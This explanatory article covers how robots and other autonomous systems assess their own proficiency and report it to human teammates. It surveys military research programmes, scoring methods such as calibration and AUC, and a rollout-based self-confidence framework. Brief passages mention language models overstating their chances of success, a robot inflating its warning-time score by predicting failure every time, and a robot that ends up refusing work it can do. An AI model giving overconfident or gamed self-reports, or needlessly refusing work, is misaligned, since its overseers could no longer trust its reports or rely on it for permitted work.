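# How autonomous systems assess their own ability and report it to human teammates

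## What autonomous systems are asked to report, and who asked

In proficiency self-assessment, a robot or other autonomous system judges how well it can do a task. The system may predict its success before it starts, estimate it while working or measure it afterwards, and then report the result to a human partner. The person needs that report to decide what to delegate, when to watch the system and when to step in. Two US Department of Defense research programmes, begun in 2018 and 2019, gave the field much of its vocabulary. Some researchers use "competence" or "competency" for the same thing.

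Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) use one example throughout *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*. A mobile robot with an arm collects bolts, screws and other parts in a bin and carries the bin to a workstation, where a person builds gearboxes from them. Together they must produce a set number of gearboxes an hour. Partway through, the robot's self-assessment yields low confidence that it can lift a bin full of screws, and it says, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." The person does not see the reason and asks for it, so the robot prepares a more detailed answer. The exchange is an illustration, not an experiment, and Norton and colleagues do not specify how the robot computes its confidence.

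### What a claim of proficiency depends on

"Unlikely to pick up the bin" is short for a longer claim. Norton and colleagues define a robot's proficiency at a task by four factors: the probability that it will accomplish the task, and to what extent; a time limit or period; the range of environmental conditions in which the claim should hold; and a standard set by the context. In the gearbox case, the person sets the standard. Norton and colleagues call her the problem holder because the robot is working on her problem. Suppose each gearbox takes one bin. A robot that carries every bin safely but needs ten minutes for each is proficient if she builds four gearboxes an hour, but not if she builds twelve. If it has only ever carried half-full bins over a dry floor, its record is little evidence of how well it would carry full bins over a wet one.

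Gautam et al. (2022) describe self-assessment as a procedure with three evaluations. The robot must determine whether it has decision-making algorithms, such as a route planner, that it can combine to do the task. They call these algorithms generators. The robot must also have a performance standard, and it must estimate its own performance and compare the estimate with that standard. Without a standard, a robot can predict that a delivery will take nine minutes, but it can't judge whether that is good enough.

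*Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* (Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, 2020) treats every claim of proficiency as relative to a goal, a system (the sensors, actuators and computing resources at hand) and an environment. A robot's proficiency can therefore change while it stays in the same room. A gripper that is good enough to deliver a bin may not be good enough to deliver it without spilling anything. If a motor in the arm weakens, yesterday's estimate is out of date. If somebody leaves a bin on the workstation, the robot has nowhere to put the next one, however well it lifts.

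The three researchers had been part of "too many conversations where people were talking past each other" over the word "proficient". They proposed that each claim should carry a preposition to state its span:

| Claim | Goals | System configurations | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient *at* | one | one | one |
| Proficient *within* | one | several | several |
| Proficient *across* | several | one | one |
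| Proficient *over* | several | several | several |

They concede that the choice of prepositions is somewhat arbitrary, but the table is still useful because it shows how quickly the evidence needed for a claim can grow. Their example is a robot that can knowingly fail in three different ways. They put the number of configurations to test at 3!, or six, which is the number of orders in which three faults can occur. If only the combination of faults matters, there are 2³, or eight, configurations, including the healthy robot. With ten environments, that makes 60 or 80 cases for a single goal. A robot that works in varied surroundings will therefore meet many conditions that nobody has tested, and has to infer its proficiency there from something other than direct tests.

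A robot's software works with stand-ins for its goal, its body and its surroundings. Gautam and colleagues call the stand-in for the goal the mechanism, which might be a reward function or the accuracy score that a classifier maximises. They call the stand-in for the body and surroundings the model, a set of assumptions about how the world works, how the robot's actions affect it and how sensor readings relate to it. They use "goal misalignment" for a mechanism that differs from what the person wants, and "model misalignment" for assumptions that don't match the facts. Either can make a robot fail even when its planner works as designed.

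They illustrate this with a robot on a long mission that plans with a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The robot keeps a tally of what followed each action. If the observed frequencies differ significantly from the probabilities, it concludes that its model is misaligned and reports that the model is probably too inaccurate for the mission. If the frequencies match but a separate test for task completion keeps returning failure, the robot concludes that its rewards do not fit the goal. It then reports that it needs to watch a person do the task for a while, and works out new rewards from what it observes (inverse reinforcement learning).

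A diagnosis of bad rewards is less reliable than a diagnosis of a bad model, because a broken completion test or a task too hard for the robot would produce the same run of failures. Gautam and colleagues present the scheme as preliminary and restrict it to detecting success or failure while the task is running.

### Before, during and after the task

A system can assess itself before, during or after a task, which the papers call a priori, in situ and post hoc assessment. Before the task, the system has only estimates of the conditions it will meet. In the gearbox case, a motion planner can output how long a planned movement should take, and the robot can compare this with a time limit and either go ahead or plan again. During the task, the system also has observations. If it has failed to pick up a screw after a preset number of attempts, it can ask for help. After the task, it has the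 outcome and can use the share of past runs that succeeded to adjust its confidence before the next one.

The timing of a report determines what the person can still do. A warning before the task lets her give the job to someone else or clear the workstation. A warning during the task lets her intervene, though screws may already be on the floor. A report after the task is too late for this bin but can change who carries the next one. According to *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* (2023), an autonomous system should, for safety, be able to identify that it will fail, is failing or has failed.

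Assessment after a task involves explaining the result as well as recording it. Norton and colleagues point out that a robot that expected to do well but did badly should consider whether it lacks proficiency or met with circumstances outside its control. If a passer-by knocked a bin out of its gripper, the failure is poor evidence about its ability to lift, and a robot that lowers its confidence after every such accident will end up refusing work it can do.

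What the robot reports can also take three forms, which Norton and colleagues rank by sophistication. The simplest is an estimate of the probability or extent of success, perhaps with how uncertain the estimate is. The second is a measurement that correlates with proficiency, predicts it or sets bounds on it, such as the number of repeated attempts or the time between failures of the vision system. The most sophisticated is an explanation of the causes behind the assessment. In one of their examples, the robot explains that it cannot grasp a screw because the screw is a metre beyond the reach of its left arm.

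The simplest of these must distinguish a low chance of success from an uncertain estimate. Norton and colleagues make this distinction, noting that a robot can be highly confident that a sequence of actions will fail. "I will almost certainly drop this bin" is a reason to give the job to somebody else, while "I cannot tell whether I will drop this bin" may be a reason to test the robot with an empty bin.

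Explanations are useful because a person given only an estimate may try to fix the wrong problem. Norton and colleagues imagine a person who learns that the robot is unlikely to retrieve a large screw and sets the screw upright to help, which changes nothing because the screw is too big for the gripper. If the robot had given the cause, she would have known to fetch the screw herself. However, an explanation is not possible in every problem, because a system may have a record of how often it succeeded but no representation of why.

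Researchers also disagree about the ranking. In the 2020 paper, Gautam and colleagues rank four levels from lowest to highest: detecting success or failure, scoring it, explaining it and predicting it. They put prediction highest because it draws on earlier outcomes and the explanations of those outcomes. Norton and colleagues define prediction by when the robot assesses itself, and they count even a rough forecast with no explanation behind it. Their scheme fits practice better, since a system can forecast from its success rate alone.

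### The loop between robot and person

Norton and colleagues describe self-assessment as part of a four-stage cycle. The robot assesses its proficiency, then communicates the result. The human processes the communication and conveys some understanding of it through a question, a gesture or a change of plan. The robot then perceives this response and infers what the human intends, values or has misunderstood.

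If the person has changed the task, for instance by moving a part within reach, the old assessment no longer applies and the robot must make a new one. If she has only not understood the message, the assessment can stand, but the robot needs to rephrase the message. A robot that cannot perceive people skips the last stage, so it cannot tell which of these has happened.

Errors can enter at any point in the cycle. The system can do harm by reporting a wrong estimate in a fluent, well-timed sentence, and even an accurate estimate is useless if the person mishears it over the noise of the workshop. Norton and colleagues therefore collect separate measures for each stage. They call the collection a starting point because researchers have not yet validated some of the measures by experiment. How measures at different stages relate to each other is also an open question. For simplicity, they assume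 one robot working with one person, and they leave out bystanders and robots in purely social roles.

Explainable AI, one of two fields that overlap with this one, tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people, including how a system works, what mistakes it can make and why it just did what it did. A robot that reports a 20% chance of success without giving a reason has assessed itself but explained nothing. A user can also have a complete explanation of an algorithm's limits and still not know whether it will be useful today. Norton and colleagues add that explanations of why a system did something concern past behaviour, whereas a robot can use a self-assessment to change its own goal or behaviour before anyone asks.

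Researchers on human-machine interaction use "transparency" to mean how well an interface lets an operator understand a system's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. A display may fully show a robot's planned route and current beliefs without giving an estimate of whether the robot will arrive. Transparency overlaps most with self-assessment when the interface includes predictions and their uncertainty.

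### SUCCESS, the Navy's university project

The Department of Defense funds basic research at universities through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). The Office of Naval Research's call for the 2018 round, *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative* (2017), listed "Self-Assessment of Proficiency for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems" as the last of its 24 topics. The office complained that existing work on self-diagnosis covered known types of fault but not the case in which nothing is broken and the system is operating beyond its experience and training data. The office added that methods that monitored only a learning system's output, or were part of that system, risked inheriting its brittleness.

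The Office of Naval Research asked for methods that use knowledge of the task, the environment, the context and the system itself, and that work before, during and after the task. It also wanted computational models of how people judge their own proficiency as they acquire a skill, and ways for machines to measure and communicate their own proficiency. The call excluded adaptation to improve proficiency. It defined proficiency as achievable performance over the full range of operating parameters, without setting a threshold for adequate performance. The definition by Norton and colleagues sets one through a time limit and a contextual standard.

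The award went to Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Brigham Young University and Tufts University for a project named SUCCESS (Self-assessment and Understanding of Competence and Conditions to Ensure System Success). Aguirre (2018), in *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense*, reports that it was worth $7.5 million over five years, including $1.2 million for UMass Lowell. That is $1.5 million a year, the top of the typical range in the call. The call offered three-year grants with an option for two more years.

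When the project started, robots had little ability to assess themselves. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018), the roboticist Aaron Steinfeld described them as ill-equipped to predict how well they would do, sense whether a task was going well or judge afterwards whether they had done a good job. Holly Yanco, who led the work at Lowell, told Aguirre that robots also could not offer an alternative: "I don't think I can do that part, but I can do this instead." The teams planned to test their methods on search tasks that need dexterity, such as reaching around obstacles to examine a hidden item, and to have a pair of two-armed Baxter robots do assembly work, solve problems and play games. They also planned to build a database of self-assessments to help predict later performance.

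Carnegie Mellon University's *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)* explains the project in terms of delegation, which requires each team member to understand the objective, estimate whether it is feasible and give a reason for accepting or refusing the task. Robots of the time could already be given objectives, and the project focused on estimating feasibility and giving reasons.

### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning

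On 31 January 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced its own programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019). CAML was to produce learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to their human teammates. The programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, listed the questions such systems should answer: when to let the machine do its job, when to supervise it, and which machine or combination of machines best suits a task.

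In Zhou's example, a passenger must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that in such conditions it tells people from inanimate objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy and fewer than 100 attempts. The passenger can weigh accuracy against experience, but on these figures the less experienced car is the better choice. If each attempt is treated as a single trial, 900 correct in 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 92%, while 98 correct in 99 gives roughly 94% to nearly 100%. The count would matter more if the second car had done the task only ten times, or if its rainy nights had all been alike and tonight's rain were heavier. The count alone doesn't show the range of conditions the car has faced, which CAML was meant to capture.

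DARPA's solicitation, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, divided the work into four areas. First, a system should discover the conditions it meets in operation and remember them. Second, it should analyse its own behaviour and summarise it as general strategies, with the circumstances that trigger them; the agency's sample rule for a self-driving car was "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." Third, it should use its experience and strategies to derive competency statements, which describe what it will do and its expected performance in terms a person can understand. The fourth area was demonstrations on military platforms. The agency wanted methods that apply to a broad class of learning systems, and excluded handcrafted solutions for single applications and the development of new learning platforms.

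Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program* reprints a clause under which CAML would evaluate how accurately a machine communicates its competency, not how humans perceive that competency. This made the programme easier to score, because evaluators could check a machine's statements against its later behaviour without recruiting operators. It also meant that a system could score well with true statements that operators misread or ignored. CAML covered the robot's half of the four-stage loop, ending when the robot makes its statement, while the SUCCESS researchers tried to measure the whole loop.

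Defense One's *DARPA trying to make autonomous systems more trustworthy* (2019) gives the length of the programme as 48 months. They consisted of three years of research and one of demonstrations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, which also lists four contracts from September and October 2019, worth $20.9 million in all:

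| Contractor | Award |
|---|---|
| Raytheon BBN Technologies | $6.0 million |
| Teledyne Scientific & Imaging | $5.4 million |
| BAE Systems Electronic Systems | $4.9 million |
| SRI International | $4.7 million |

Universities also took part. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* announced research on how robots can model the competency of their perception algorithms, and Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* records $135,030 in DARPA funding for work from January 2021 to November 2022.

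Both programmes have run their planned course. The five years planned for SUCCESS ran to 2023, and a journal accepted the assumption-tracking paper, which the same Navy grant supported, in February of that year. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still described CAML in the present tense in March 2023 and listed Lael Rudd as project lead. DARPA's *CAML* page has since marked the programme as complete. The Navy's interest fits within a broader programme, Office of Naval Research's *Science of Autonomy*, whose aims include more systematic ways to understand the "mission proficiency" of new autonomy methods.

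## How to score a system's judgement of its own ability

*Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* treats a robot's ability to evaluate its own proficiency as separate from the proficiency itself. For example, a robot that drops nine bins out of ten is bad at carrying bins, but it is good at self-assessment if it correctly reports before each attempt whether it will drop the bin. A supervisor can then still use it for the one bin in ten that it will deliver. A robot that delivers nine bins out of ten and predicts success every time is better at carrying, but its predictions don't help the supervisor identify the bin it will drop. To score self-assessment, researchers compare the robot's prediction for each mission with the outcome.

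Task performance does not measure how well a system judges its own ability. In *iAm.md* (2026), a robot uses a document about its configuration to assess its skills. It succeeded in 4 of 10 grasps with the document and 0 of 19 without it. These counts suggest that the document helped the robot grasp objects, but a robot can get better at grasping without getting better at predicting whether its grasps will succeed.

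### Discriminability, calibration and the Brier score

Discriminability is how well the stated probabilities separate missions that succeed from missions that fail. Suppose the supervisor lets the robot start only when its stated probability exceeds a threshold. Each threshold allows a share of the missions that would succeed (the true positive rate) and a share of those that would fail (the false positive rate). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the predictions matters, so a robot that divided all its probabilities by ten would keep the same AUC.

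Calibration is how closely a system's reported confidence matches its actual success rate. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which deals with robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements, defines perfect calibration as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c from 0 to 1. C is the confidence the robot reports, and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. For example, a perfectly calibrated robot succeeds in 80% of the trials for which it reports 80% confidence.

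A robot seldom repeats exactly the same number often enough for anyone to check this directly, so researchers group similar predictions. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, sort them into ten bins of equal width and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |pᵢ − fᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of all predictions that fall in bin *i*, pᵢ is the average stated probability in that bin, and fᵢ is the fraction of the missions in that bin that succeeded.

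The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, again with 1 for success and 0 for failure. It needs no bins. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Poor separation and poor calibration both raise the score.

### Two robots, ten missions

Suppose two robots each attempt ten missions and succeed in seven. Robot A estimates its probability of success as 0.7 before every mission. Robot B estimates 0.9 before each of its successes and 0.8 before each of its failures.

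| | AUC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Robot B | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.199 |

Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs of one success and one failure. Robot A predicts 0.7 for every mission, so all its pairs are ties, while Robot B ranks all 21 correctly. Robot A's predictions fall in a single bin with a success rate of 0.7, so its calibration error is 0. Robot B predicts 0.9 for the successes, which is off by 0.1, and 0.8 for the failures, which is off by 0.8, so its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. The Brier scores are 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for Robot A and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.199 for Robot B.

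The Brier scores are almost equal although the robots have opposite faults, so the supervisor can't tell from the Brier score alone which fault she has to deal with. She can use Robot A's figures for decisions about the missions as a whole, such as whether to deploy the robot or how many deliveries to expect from ten attempts, but not for choosing which missions to watch. She can use Robot B's figures for that, because she will catch every failure if she watches the three missions with the lowest figures. However, she has to treat the figures as a ranking, because those three missions will all fail if she takes their 0.8 at face value and lets them go ahead unwatched.

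Robot B's fault is also easier to repair. Once the supervisor has enough records to see that missions rated 0.8 have failed, she can relabel that number. Robot A gives every mission the same number, so relabelling it can't tell the missions apart. Two standard methods relabel predictions automatically. Platt calibration fits a logistic curve to past predictions and outcomes, and isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases. Neither reverses the order of two predictions, so the AUC changes little. In a simulated navigation task, Cao and colleagues found that Platt calibration cut the calibration error from 9.2% to 0.7%, while the AUC went from 0.916 to 0.911. Isotonic regression cut the error to 1.3%, with an AUC of 0.918.

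Cao and colleagues propose reporting AUC and calibration error together, and evidence from other systems supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict their own success. Every model was overconfident, yet most separated successes from failures better than chance. AUC alone would have hidden the overconfidence, but without AUC the predictions would have looked useless.

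Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, each including its lower edge, Robot B's predictions of 0.8 and 0.9 fall in the same bin. Their average of 0.87 is then compared with a success rate of 0.7, and the error drops from 0.31 to 0.17 even though the predictions are the same.

### Scores for decisions

AUC summarises every threshold, but a supervisor has to pick one. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the success rate she would get at each threshold. The evaluator ranks the missions by stated probability of success, rejects the lowest-ranked share and calculates the success rate of the rest. For Robot B, the success rate is 70% if the supervisor rejects no missions, 78% if she rejects one, 88% if she rejects two and 100% if she rejects three. For Robot A, the curve stays flat at 70% on average, because she has no basis for choosing which missions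 to reject.

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) promotes a version of this curve for computer vision systems that can decline to interpret an image. Its horizontal axis is the share of images the system accepts, so the curve runs the other way. Another version, the risk-coverage curve, plots the error rate on accepted cases against the share accepted. Researchers often reduce it to the area underneath, but Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) point out in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* that the area doesn't show what share to accept. That share depends on how serious a failure would be.

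A risk-averse reward gives the robot points for a correct decision, deducts points for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining. Zhang and colleagues use +1, −0.5 and 0. In general, if a success earns 1 point and a failed attempt loses C points, attempting a mission gains points on average when the probability of success exceeds C/(1 + C). The table gives each robot's total score over ten missions if it follows this rule using its own stated probabilities. The last column is for Robot B after relabelling, when it states a probability of 1 before each success and 0 before each failure.

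| Cost of a failed attempt | Attempt if probability exceeds | Robot A | Robot B | Robot B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | −2 | 7 |
| 5 | 83% | 0 | 7 | 7 |

When the penalty for failure is 3, Robot A correctly declines every task, while Robot B attempts them all and loses points despite its perfect AUC. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models offered tasks with a high penalty for failure. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too optimistic, so the decisions were poor.

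The total reward still mixes self-assessment with performance, since a robot that nearly always succeeds will score well without ever declining a task. A fair test compares the robot's total reward with what it would get by attempting every task and by attempting none, as Zhang and colleagues did. They also varied the penalty for an error to see when their failure predictor helped. In one of six applications it helped at any penalty from 0.14 to 9, but in another only from 0.41 to 0.67.

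### Scores for time

For a task with a deadline, the evaluator can compare predicted with actual completion time. An error matters most when the two times fall on opposite sides of the deadline, so the average error isn't enough. If the robot has ten minutes to deliver a bin, predicts four and takes six, the person building gearboxes loses nothing. If it predicts nine and takes eleven, the error is still two minutes, but she has to wait. Norton and colleagues also measure the gap between when the robot predicted it would fail and when it did.

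Forecasting time is how long before a failure the system gives its warning. How much is enough depends on who has to respond. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes a drone that predicts when its own vision will be unreliable. It flew through forest at 1.5 metres a second and chose among paths 5 metres long, so each path took a little over three seconds. Three seconds' notice may be enough for an automatic manoeuvre but is very little for a person who is looking elsewhere.

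A robot could maximize its forecasting time by predicting failure at the start of every mission, so forecasting time means little without the rate of false alarms. Norton and colleagues describe a curve of warning time at several levels of confidence. A supervisor could use it to see how much notice she would lose by waiting for a more certain warning. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* addresses the related trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. It describes failure predictors trained for a drone and a robotic gripper, with bounds on their error rates. Designers can accept more errors of one kind to get fewer of the other.

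### The wider list of measures

Norton and colleagues list thirteen measures for a robot's self-assessment, and separate ones for its messages and for what people understand. Only six of the thirteen test the robot's judgement. The other seven describe how the work is going, and the robot can use them as evidence when it assesses itself.

| Category | Tests of the robot's judgement | Evidence about its performance |
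|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Alignment of uncertainty and performance; risk-averse reward; uncertainty reduction | None |
| Performance | Accuracy-rejection curves | Mission progress; replanning triggers |
| Time | Predicted against actual completion time; forecasting time | Productive time; reliability |
| Events | None | Interventions; repeated attempts; violations of performance envelopes |

Alignment of uncertainty and performance is a correlation between how much a model's outputs vary and how well the robot does when it uses them. If the robot does badly mainly when the variance is high, high variance can serve as a warning. Uncertainty reduction measures whether a robot can pick the training examples it will learn the most from, which is important when a person has to supply the examples.

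The measures of performance include mission progress, which is the number or share of sub-tasks completed, and productive time, which is how long the robot works before it needs help. Reliability is how long the robot keeps meeting its performance standard, often expressed as the mean time between failures. The evaluator also counts how often the robot leaves its performance envelope, a range of acceptable performance set, for example, from past experience. A robot with a long time between failures may still be unable to predict the next one. The thirteen measures do not include AUC or expected calibration error.

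### Obstacles to a fair score

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, a 2021 paper on robot navigation, explains that catastrophic failures are too rare to provide the data needed to learn to predict them directly from camera images. Having few failures also makes scores unstable. If Robot B had given 0.95 instead of 0.8 before one of its three failures, its AUC would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.67. Calibration measurements are also unreliable when there are few missions. A robot that correctly reports a 70% chance of success on every mission will succeed exactly seven times in only 27% of ten-mission tests. In the other 73%, it will appear to be off by at least 0.1.

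More testing helps, but it takes longer as robots improve. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average, or about eleven minutes at its test speed, before its pilot had to step in. At that rate, an evaluator would need more than 18 hours of flight to collect 100 interventions.

Researchers therefore produce failures deliberately or find a substitute for them. Cao and colleagues collected 13,844 samples from a Sawyer robot arm arranging blocks, and 10,110 of them (73%) came from runs with a camera failure. The samples are moments within runs, so they represent far fewer independent attempts. Camera failures would also be rarer in normal service, and calibration measured on one mix of conditions may not hold on another. For example, *Blind Spots* (2026) tested language models on two benchmarks of command-line tasks. On the harder one, all the models lowered their predictions of success,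 but by less than their actual success fell, so their overconfidence grew by two to three percentage points.

Daftry and colleagues labelled 60,000 images from a drone without needing a crash for each failure. The drone flew using images from one camera while a stereo pair recorded more reliable distances. For each image, the researchers used those distances to check what fraction of the candidate paths the drone had correctly judged to be clear or blocked. This fraction includes paths the drone never takes, so a low one doesn't necessarily mean the drone would have crashed.

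Someone also has to decide what counts as failure. Cao and colleagues describe their performance standard as "subjectively defined". In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), the robot ran 100 simulations of each navigation task, and the experimenters counted a total reward of zero or more as desirable. A different threshold would have produced a different assessment from the same runs. If the threshold is so lenient that every mission succeeds, the AUC is undefined because there are no failures to rank.

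The standard for counting an answer as correct can decide how useful self-assessment appears. Zhang and colleagues say they set theirs so that 65% of images counted as correct. A system that always decided would then score 0.65 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.475 points per image, and one that declined every wrong case would score 0.65, so even a perfect failure predictor could add only 37%. Yet they report gains of up to seven times, which is impossible at that standard. Such gains would be possible if 65% of the images had counted as wrong, because always deciding would then score 0.025 points per image and declining every wrong case would score 0.35, fourteen times as much.

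Human intervention can also hide whether a system would have failed. Daftry and colleagues counted an intervention when the drone's pilot took over to prevent a crash he judged inevitable, so nobody saw whether it would have happened. The drone's own responses hid outcomes too. Whenever its failure score exceeded 0.5, it spent three seconds moving in directions chosen to give it better images. If the flight then continued safely, the manoeuvre might have worked or the alarm might have been false.

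In the gearbox case, suppose the robot gives itself a 20% chance of placing a bin on a crowded workstation. The person clears a space and the robot succeeds. If the evaluator pairs the 20% with the success, a useful warning counts as a bad forecast. Leaving such missions out removes many of the cases in which the robot expected trouble, and counting them as failures assumes that the warning was right. The evaluator can avoid these problems by recording the predictions, showing them to nobody and letting every mission run, including those the robot would have refused. This is acceptable in simulation or where failures do little damage, but not when a drone is about to hit a tree.

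Norton and colleagues acknowledge that their new measures may be less fully defined than the established ones, and that the method of calculation can vary between systems. Even a simple count can depend on rules outside the robot. In their example of an urgent mission, the robot is allowed to retry or replan fewer times, so humans intervene more often. Two teams could therefore report different intervention counts for the same robot if one allowed it three attempts to pick up a screw and the other allowed it ten.

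## Predicting success by simulating the task

A robot that plans with a model of the world can also use that model to predict how well it will do. Before it moves, it simulates the task many times and examines the outcomes of these simulated runs, or rollouts. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder built the Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework around this method. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the framework in full.

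Machine self-confidence is a system's estimate of its ability to do the tasks a person assigns to it. Hutchins and colleagues first used the term for indicators whose values designers set by hand for each system. The Colorado group later wanted the system to calculate the values itself, from quantities its planner already produces. They also split self-confidence into separately scored factors, because a robot can plan a poor route on a correct map, or the reverse. They see their framework as a complement to checking a robot's assumptions one by one, since a complex system has more assumptions than a designer can list.

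### A delivery truck and its decision process

The running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Before each run, a dispatcher who knows little about the truck's software must decide whether to send it.

The truck plans with a Markov decision process, the kind of task description that Gautam and colleagues used for their robot on a long mission. Each state records where the truck and the gang are. The truck's actions are to go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put. The model is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the truck got there. In one version, the truck gets a reward of −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches it and +1,000 if it reaches its destination.

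A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and a solver is an algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Value iteration, an exact solver, works through every state and action, which takes too long on large maps. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible futures only from the current state. It finds an approximate policy quickly and improves that policy if given more time.

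### The five factors

Each factor examines a different part of this process.

| Factor | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Command interpretation | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right task and rewards? | Proposal |
| Model validity | Does the model match the real world? | Working check during the task |
| Solver quality | Is the policy good enough, given the model? | Working algorithm |
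| Outcome assessment | Will the policy produce acceptable results? | Working algorithm |
| Past performance | What does experience with similar tasks suggest? | Proposal |

Israelsen and colleagues give algorithms for outcome assessment and solver quality. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) described these as the only factors that had been fully implemented, and added a measure of model validity.

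The factors that are still only proposals depend more on human judgement. To assess command interpretation, the truck would have to check whether its rewards match the dispatcher's preferences, and Israelsen and colleagues think existing methods for checking rewards could be adapted for this. It would also have to check whether its states cover everything the dispatcher cares about. If she wants the truck to avoid potholes but its model doesn't include them, no choice of rewards will help. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can detect such an omission.

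As evidence of past performance, the truck might use records of its own earlier deliveries or those of another company's trucks. If high fuel prices led the gang to ambush trucks instead of chasing them, these records could show the change before the truck's designers knew of it. Israelsen and colleagues don't give a formula for weighting this evidence.

### Outcome assessment, step by step

Outcome assessment takes four steps. First, the truck simulates the delivery many times under its policy. It then adds up the rewards in each rollout to get a distribution of total rewards. Next, it compares this distribution with *z\**, the lowest total the user will accept. Finally, it converts the comparison into a score between −1 and 1.

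The comparison uses two averages called partial moments. The upper partial moment (UPM) averages the amounts by which rollouts exceed the threshold, counting a rollout below it as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) does the same for shortfalls. With *f(z)* as the probability density of the total reward *z*:

UPM = ∫ (z − z\*) f(z) dz, over z above z\*

LPM = ∫ (z\* − z) f(z) dz, over z below z\*

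Score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The score is 1 if every rollout exceeds the threshold, −1 if every rollout falls short, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance. The full formula has a parameter that controls how steeply the score changes around zero, and the version here uses the standard setting of 1.

Suppose the truck runs ten rollouts. In seven it delivers the doughnuts, with total rewards of 700, 600, 600, 500, 400, 300 and 200. In the other three the gang catches it, and the totals are −1,200, −1,300 and −1,500. With a threshold of 0, a delivery is acceptable if it takes no more than ten steps.

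- The gains add up to 3,300, so UPM = 3,300 / 10 = 330.
- The shortfalls add up to 4,000, so LPM = 4,000 / 10 = 400.
- The score is (330 − 400) / (330 + 400) = −0.10.

If the dispatcher wants delivery within five steps, the threshold rises to 500. UPM is then 40, LPM is 610 and the score is −0.88, although the rollouts are the same.

The score is negative at a threshold of 0 even though the truck delivers in 70% of rollouts, because the penalties for capture outweigh the rewards for delivery. UPM plus LPM is the reward's average distance from the threshold, here 730, and UPM minus LPM is always the average reward minus the threshold, here −70. The score therefore has the same sign as this difference. A dispatcher who reads the score as a probability of success will be misled.

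Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that compares only the shares of rollouts above and below the threshold, ignoring the size of the margins. For the ten rollouts, it gives (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.4. Adding 1 and halving converts this score back into a probability, here 70%, which can be checked against real deliveries with the Brier score. The dispatcher learns more about the stakes from the version with margins, but she can't recover the probability from it.

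The version with margins can also give the same score to very different risks. A policy that gains 10 points in 90% of runs and loses 30 in the rest scores 0.5, as does one that gains 270 points in 10% of runs and loses 10 in the rest. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest giving large margins more weight or calculating the score at a range of thresholds.

In their own test, they ran 10,000 rollouts of the truck with an exact policy. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its goal, so the score was below zero. No better policy existed for that model, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the roads and starting positions. They then compared three road networks, with 1,000 rollouts on each. The score was lowest where the truck could not reach the goal without being caught, and highest where it had several escape routes.

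### Outcomes other than reward

A threshold in reward points is hard to set for anyone who didn't design the rewards. A low total also doesn't show which outcome went wrong, because it can result from a slow delivery or a capture. Generalised outcome assessment lets the user ask about an outcome directly, such as the time taken or the battery charge left at the end.

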